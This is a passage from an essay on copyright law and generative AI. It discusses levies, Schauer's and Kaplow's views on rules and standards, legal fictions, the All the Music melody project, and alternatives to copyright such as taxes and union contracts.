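India's idea has a precedent in the 1909 law that Congress passed in response to the piano-roll decision. Once a composer had allowed one mechanical recording of a song, anyone could make another for two cents a copy. This removed the need to bargain over every song, but Congress left the rate at two cents until 1978, while prices rose more than sixfold. A legislature that sets the price of training today could easily make the same mistake, and nobody yet knows what a fair price would be.

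Many European countries let people copy music and films for themselves and charge a levy in return. Manufacturers pay it on blank discs, phones or printers, and collecting societies share the money among copyright owners. Oddly, a person who buys a phone to photograph her children pays it too, but the levy means nobody has to monitor what people do at home.

Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar in Amsterdam, has suggested a similar levy on the output of generative systems, whatever they were trained on, to support human authors. Unlike training rules, the levy would reach developers who train abroad, because it would apply to sales within the country. It could also pay the writers whom Chhabria's dilution theory leaves out because no developer copied their books. But since payment would no longer depend on copying, it would be hard to decide which authors should receive the money and how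 much, and the levy would be closer to a tax that funds the arts than to copyright.

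## When an odd result is a reason to change the rule

A country that replaced its opt-out with Senftleben's levy would exchange one set of odd results for another. Some legal philosophers think a rule that never gave an odd result would hardly be a rule at all, and legal philosophers have argued for decades about when an odd result justifies changing a rule.

### Why good rules give silly answers

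Most legal rules have a purpose, and each rule is a generalisation about how to achieve it. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) gives the example of the minimum driving age. Legislators want only responsible people to drive, so they set the age at sixteen. That keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. Similarly, a restaurant's "no dogs" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not a bear.

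A waiter who meets the guide dog can consider the sign's purpose and let the dog in. But if he may do that whenever he thinks the purpose requires it, Schauer argues, the sign is only a rule of thumb. A rule constrains people only if they follow it even in some cases where it serves its purpose badly, so any real rule will sometimes give a wrong answer.

Odd results can be worth tolerating because officials make mistakes too. Schauer accepts that obeying rules will produce some "downright silly results", but officials who may depart from a rule will produce others, by misjudging what is just or by making "a silly calculation of silliness". He compares the two by multiplying how often each kind of mistake happens by the harm it does. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in 50 cases out of 1,000, and each mistake costs somebody $1,000. Officials free to depart from the rule might correct 40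 of those mistakes but wrongly make exceptions in 60 other cases. They would make 70 mistakes in total, so following the rule would save $20,000, even though critics could still point to 50 absurd results.

Schauer did not think rules should always be followed. He described American judges as following a rule unless they have a very strong reason not to. In 1889 New York's highest court refused to let a man who had murdered his grandfather inherit under the grandfather's will, although the statute on wills had no exception for murderers. In 1985, by contrast, the Supreme Court upheld a badly drafted law that required people with mining claims to file papers before 31 December, and a family that had filed on that day lost its claims.

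Fair use is a standard, a general test that a court applies after someone has acted. Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more for the people who have to interpret them, including judges. A rule is therefore cheaper overall only if enough people have to apply it. Suppose a training statute cost $10 million to negotiate and a vague test cost $1 million. If each developer then spent $20,000 on legal advice under the statute and $200,000 under the test, the statute would be cheaper overall if there were more than 50 developers.

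Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to comply when they can easily find out what the law requires. This favours clear answers about ownership, because millions of people type prompts and few of them will consult a lawyer. The Copyright Office's position that prompts alone are not enough for copyright may be unfair to Allen, but most people can understand it. A badly drafted rule, such as section 9(3), lacks this advantage.

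### Who may correct a rule

People who agree that a rule has given a bad answer may still disagree about who should change it. Schauer's example is the US Constitution, which requires senators to be at least 30. If Congress decided that 35 now better matched the maturity the framers had in mind, it could not raise the age by an ordinary law.

Judges face the same question when a statute has a strange result. American courts have long held that they may depart from a statute's clear words to avoid an absurd outcome, on the theory that Congress did not foresee that outcome and would not have wanted it. Manning (2003), in *The Absurdity Doctrine*, objected that judges cannot know this. An odd phrase may have been a compromise needed to pass the bill, so a judge who corrects it may undo that compromise.

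In copyright, for example, a commissioned contribution to a film or a magazine can be a work made for hire, but a commissioned novel generally cannot. This seemingly arbitrary difference came out of long negotiations between authors, publishers and other industries before the 1976 Act, and a judge who added novels to the list of eligible commissioned works would take away something the authors had won.

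Manning's argument relies on a contested view of lawmaking as trading among interest groups, and it is weaker where nobody bargained over the point. Nobody gave anything up in 1976 to stop the Creativity Machine from being an author. But judges have another reason to be cautious. Law & Liberty's *Mike Ramsey on Scalia and the Absurdity Rule* quotes a warning from Justice Antonin Scalia and his co-author Bryan Garner that correcting absurdities "can be a slippery slope". Judges who start with obvious mistakes may end up rewriting laws to fit their own views of what is reasonable.

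Congress told judges to weigh the circumstances of each fair use case, so they can consider an odd result without changing the statute. They would be changing it if they accepted a machine as an author. Courts can therefore respond to many odd results about training, but most changes to ownership need a legislature.

### When a legal fiction becomes dangerous

Courts and legislatures can also avoid a bad result by pretending that the facts are different. Stern (2017) recounts in *The Ethics of Legal Fictions* that English judges once accepted the statement that Bordeaux was in London so that they could hear a dispute that otherwise belonged in France.

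The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller wrote the standard account of such fictions in the early 1930s. He defined a legal fiction as a statement that the speaker knows to be at least partly false, or a false statement that people recognise as useful. According to Knauer's *Legal fictions and juristic truth*, he thought a fiction was dangerous only when people believed it. One of his examples was the old saying that husband and wife are one person in law. The courts did not treat them as one, so the phrase misled anyone who relied on it. According to the encyclopedia article *Constitutional Fictions*, Fuller compared fictions to scaffolding, which should be taken down once it has served its purpose.

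By this test, treating companies as authors is fairly safe, because nobody believes that a film studio itself imagines its films. This legal fiction caused trouble when Thaler used it as evidence that a machine could also be an author, which went well beyond the purpose Congress had given it.

The Victorian jurist Henry Maine described a kind of fiction that is harder to notice, in which a rule changes while everyone pretends it is the same. If a court called the baker the author of her fox picture because she had typed one sentence, it would keep the word "author" but reward whoever started the software instead of whoever made the creative choices. A legislature that creates a separate right, as Ukraine's did, has to defend the change openly.

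"Learning" may be another example. For engineers, the word is useful shorthand for adjusting a model's weights. It becomes risky when a lawyer argues that a company may train a model on books for free because people may learn from books for free. The conclusion may be right, but it needs a better reason than the shared word.

### Identical poems and identical files

In *Sheldon et al. v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation et al*, the federal appeals judge Learned Hand considered a claim that the film *Letty Lynton* had copied a play (Hand, 1936). The studio had filled the record with older works that used the same dramatic incidents, as though the play had to be new. Hand replied that a work only has to be original, and he gave a strange example. If "by some magic" a man who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" composed it again, he would be the author of his version. Others could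 copy Keats's poem but not his, even though every word was the same.

The rule's purpose explains this absurd-sounding result, as it does for the two poets in *Feist*. The example also has almost no practical importance, because two people are very unlikely to write the same 50 lines independently.

In *What Colour are your bits?*, the computer scientist Matthew Skala (2004) explained why such results bother programmers so much. He used "Colour" to mean the facts about a file that matter in law but that nobody can discover by examining it, such as who made it and where it came from. Programmers regard two files with the same ones and zeros as the same file, but to a lawyer one may be an illegal copy and the other not.

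Skala's main example was Monolith, a program that scrambled a copyrighted file by comparing it bit by bit with a public one, writing 1 where they differed and 0 where they matched. If the copyrighted file began 1011 and the public one 0110, the scrambled file began 1101. Comparing 1101 with 0110 in the same way gives 1011 again, so anyone with the scrambled and public files could recover the original. Monolith's designers suggested that the scrambled file was random-looking data that nobody could own. Skala answered that its origin still mattered, even if a random number generator could have produced the same bits.

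He added that programmers care about origins too. After a virus infection, they reinstall the operating system from a disk they trust, because the copy on the computer may be infected. This makes it less strange that Anthropic could lawfully keep its scan of *The Herd* but not the pirated copies.

Skala's idea is an answer to the claim that weights cannot infringe because they are only numbers, but it does not settle whether a trained model is a copy. If copyright followed everything that came from a protected work, a historian would need permission to use facts from another historian's book. A copy has to come from the work and contain some of its expression, which is why the Munich judges looked for the lyrics in OpenAI's models.

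### Every melody of twelve notes

Hand's impossible coincidence is quite likely with short melodies. Damien Riehl, a lawyer and musician, and the programmer Noah Rubin wrote software that generated every sequence of 12 notes using eight pitches. There are 8 to the power of 12, or 68,719,476,736, such sequences. According to Input's *Algorithm found every possible pop melody*, the program made 300,000 a second, so generating them all would take less than three days. The project's page, Damien Riehl's *All the Music*, now gives a total of 471 billion melodies, which the two men have dedicated to the public domain.

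They wanted to protect songwriters from lawsuits over melodies, which a songwriter can lose without meaning to copy anything. In 1976 a judge held that George Harrison had unconsciously copied the earlier hit "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord".

Riehl argued that the melodies are numbers, and that "under copyright law, numbers are facts", as quoted in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Every Pop Melody Possible Is Now in the Public Domain* (2020). But a computer also stores a novel as a number, and nobody thinks that makes the novel a fact. Huber, in *Falling Flat*, also rejects the argument and concludes that melodies made by such a program have no copyright.

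If Huber is right, Riehl and Rubin had no copyright to give away, because they chose the pitches and the length but made no selection among the possible combinations. That matters less than it seems, since an unowned melody is free to use anyway. The bigger problem is Hand's rule, under which a songwriter who independently writes one of the listed melodies is still the author of her own version, like the man in Hand's example who composes Keats's ode without having known it. The list also can't free a melody that somebody already owned.

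TechnoLlama's *Can someone copyright every possible melody* describes how the project might still help a defendant who says she took the tune from the list, or force a claimant to show that he didn't take his from it. But few judges would believe that anyone had found a good tune among 68.7 billion. Anyone looking up a particular melody would have to specify its 12 notes, and so would already have composed it.

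The project does show how easily two people can write the same tune by accident. If songwriters chose their 12 notes at random, about 309,000 melodies would be enough for an even chance that two of them matched. Real songwriters prefer pleasant tunes, so a match should take fewer melodies, although the calculation leaves out rhythm, which also differs between songs. Whether or not the list has an author, a court should therefore want more evidence of copying than a short shared phrase and the earlier song's popularity.

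### Testing the argument from odd results

People who object to a copyright rule often describe one strange case and conclude that the rule should go. Set out in full, the argument needs several more steps:

1. The rule leads to this result.
2. The result offends common sense.
3. The rule's purpose does not justify the result.
4. Such cases are common or harmful enough to matter.
5. Another rule would do better, even counting its own odd results and the cost of the change.

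If all five are true, somebody with the authority to change the rule has a good reason to do so.

It is often unclear whose common sense should count. Krishnakumar's *Practical Consequences in Statutory Interpretation* (2026) covers 667 Supreme Court cases about statutes, decided between 2006 and 2022. In 52.8% of them, at least one opinion referred to the practical consequences of an interpretation. In 41.7% of the cases where the justices divided, the two sides offered competing accounts of those consequences.

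In one of her examples, *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), each side found an absurd result in the other's rule. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use for his work. The majority held that this did not break a law against computer misuse, because otherwise a person who embellished an online dating profile might be a criminal. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that, on the majority's reading, the law would not cover a scientist who used his access to atomic weapon blueprints to help an unfriendly country.

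Intuitions also conflict in the AI cases. Allen thinks it absurd that he owns so little after writing 624 prompts, while many artists think it absurd that he won the prize. Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about whether training AI is like teaching schoolchildren to write. An intuition is better evidence when the people who hold it have nothing to gain and would still hold it if the parties changed places. A novelist who wants payment for AI training might ask whether she would also pay the writers she learned from.

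The purpose of a rule may explain a result that seems odd, as it does with Hand's poet and the unprotected telephone listings in *Feist*. But a purpose can justify having a rule without justifying its exact limits. The mining law needed a deadline, but that need doesn't explain why the last day of the year was too late. Changes in technology can also undermine a rule's purpose. *Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Double Bind*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that copyright was built on the assumption that only humans create. Lawmakers may have thought that rewarding human creators also encouraged the production of new works, and they did not have to choose between those goals until software could produce works without a human creator.

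Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often an odd result occurs. Sherwin (2006) explains in *Judges as Rulemakers* that the case in front of a judge tends to seem more typical than it is, and that the judge wants a just outcome for the parties. Thaler's picture has no owner partly because he insisted that no human had made it, which few applicants will do. Allen's hundreds of prompts are unusual too. A rule written to help him would also apply to people who type one sentence and print the first result, and there are probably far more of them.

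Many proposals fail because the replacement rule would have problems of its own. Getty's reading of the British statute would have covered the furniture maker's chair as well as Stable Diffusion, and a law like section 9(3) would give an unowned picture an owner but leave people arguing over who that is.

The piano-roll ruling of 1908 is a rare case that meets every test for changing a rule. The ruling defeated the purpose of copyright, American manufacturers were making more than a million rolls a year, and the rule that replaced it required them to pay a small fee that they could easily calculate.

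### Adapting copyright by analogy

Judges can deal with AI by comparing it with something they already know. In *Generative AI Is a Crisis for Copyright Law* (Issues in Science and Technology), Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz expect a substantial reworking of copyright, but courts have so far mostly relied on comparisons, likening an image generator to a camera and to a hired painter, and training to reading, teaching and photocopying. This approach needs no legislation, and it worked for photography in Sarony's case.

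One objection to arguing by analogy is that whoever chooses the comparison can decide the case. The Beijing judges compared Li's AI tool to a camera, while the Copyright Office compared Allen's to a hired painter. An analogy is useful if it identifies the fact that matters, such as who decided the visible details of a picture. It helps much less with the amount of harm, for which judges may need sales figures.

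### Changing what copyright measures

Some scholars would change the question that courts ask in copyright cases. In *Fair Learning* (2021), the American legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey argued that courts should generally allow copying of protected works for machine learning. Their main reason was that a system usually needs the facts, ideas and patterns in the works, which nobody owns, and can reach them only by copying the expression. They also argued that the works in a training set may have millions of owners, so a developer who needed permission from all of them would often have to abandon the project. They were less confident that courts should allow copying for systems that use expression to produce competing expression.

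Chatbots make that exception very important. A language model learns grammar and facts from a novel, but it also learns how to write scenes, and sometimes it memorises the sentences. A court could look at what the model retains, using the reconstruction test that Cooper and Grimmelmann proposed. That would protect "Atemlos" against OpenAI without requiring a licence for every web page. It would not help a writer whose sales fall because a model has learned to write well, so a court that took this approach would be rejecting Chhabria's dilution theory.

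Lemley later argued, in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down* (2024), that AI also disturbs the rule on ownership. When someone uses an image generator, the person supplies mainly ideas, which copyright does not protect, and the software supplies most of the expression. If courts protected creative prompts instead, they could no longer rely on comparing the finished works, because two people can get different pictures from the same prompt or similar pictures from different prompts. The Shanghai ruling on the jellyfish prompts shows another difficulty. Protecting a short list of features would come close to letting the person who wrote it own a style.

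James Grimmelmann's *Copyright for Literate Robots* (2016) described an earlier odd result. American courts had generally excused copying when only a computer would read the copies, as with Google's scans, while copying for human readers still required permission. Grimmelmann worried that copyright was coming to value human readers less than machines. The rulings against Ross and Anthropic have since limited machines' advantage, because the courts considered what Ross built and how Anthropic got its books. The law could treat human and machine reading more equally by making both easier, for example by letting libraries lend digital books more freely. Requiring permission for all machine reading would also be more equal, but it would restrict search engines and medical researchers as well as chatbots.

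### Using other laws

In *The AI-Copyright Trap* (2025), the Canadian legal scholar Carys Craig argues that copyright is usually the wrong tool for dealing with generative AI. She says people rely on it because they mistakenly assume that anything valuable must belong to somebody, that copying without permission is wrong in itself, and that more copyright will rescue struggling artists. She thinks stronger rights would mostly serve a small group of powerful companies. *ARTificial* (2024), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, also concludes that copyright is badly suited to generative AI.

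Some complaints about AI clearly belong outside copyright law. *What Qualifies as Creativity* draws on work by Lemley and Ouellette (2025) to distinguish plagiarism from copyright infringement. A student who submits an essay written by a chatbot probably hasn't infringed anyone's copyright, but she has cheated, and her university can deal with that.

Labour agreements can protect people's work directly. After a strike in 2023, Hollywood screenwriters won a contract that bars studios from treating AI-generated text as a writer's work or making writers use AI. A studio therefore cannot hand a screenwriter a chatbot's draft and pay her only for a rewrite. This works because screenwriters have a strong union. Most novelists and illustrators are self-employed, so in the United States they could break competition law by agreeing on prices.

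Competition law might help a publisher that has to let a company use its articles in AI answers in order to appear in that company's search results. The authorities would first have to show that the company dominates a market, which takes years. They could do nothing for a romance novelist losing readers to thousands of small sellers.

Craig prefers taxes to large collective licensing schemes. In AI lab TL;DR's podcast *The Copyright Trap and AI Policy*, she suggests that governments should "properly tax big tech" and spend the money on things society values, including culture and the arts. Like Senftleben's levy, a tax could fund writers whose books no developer copied. It could also support beginners who have not published anything. But a government could collect the tax for artists and later spend it on roads, and writers who criticised the government might worry about who awards the grants.

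The Anthropic settlement is evidence for both sides. Copyright produced $1.5 billion, far more than any arts fund has obtained from an AI company, but the owners of unregistered books got none of it. A novelist who mainly wants an income might do better from a well-designed tax. If she wants to keep her books out of a model altogether, she will still need copyright or a law like the European opt-out.
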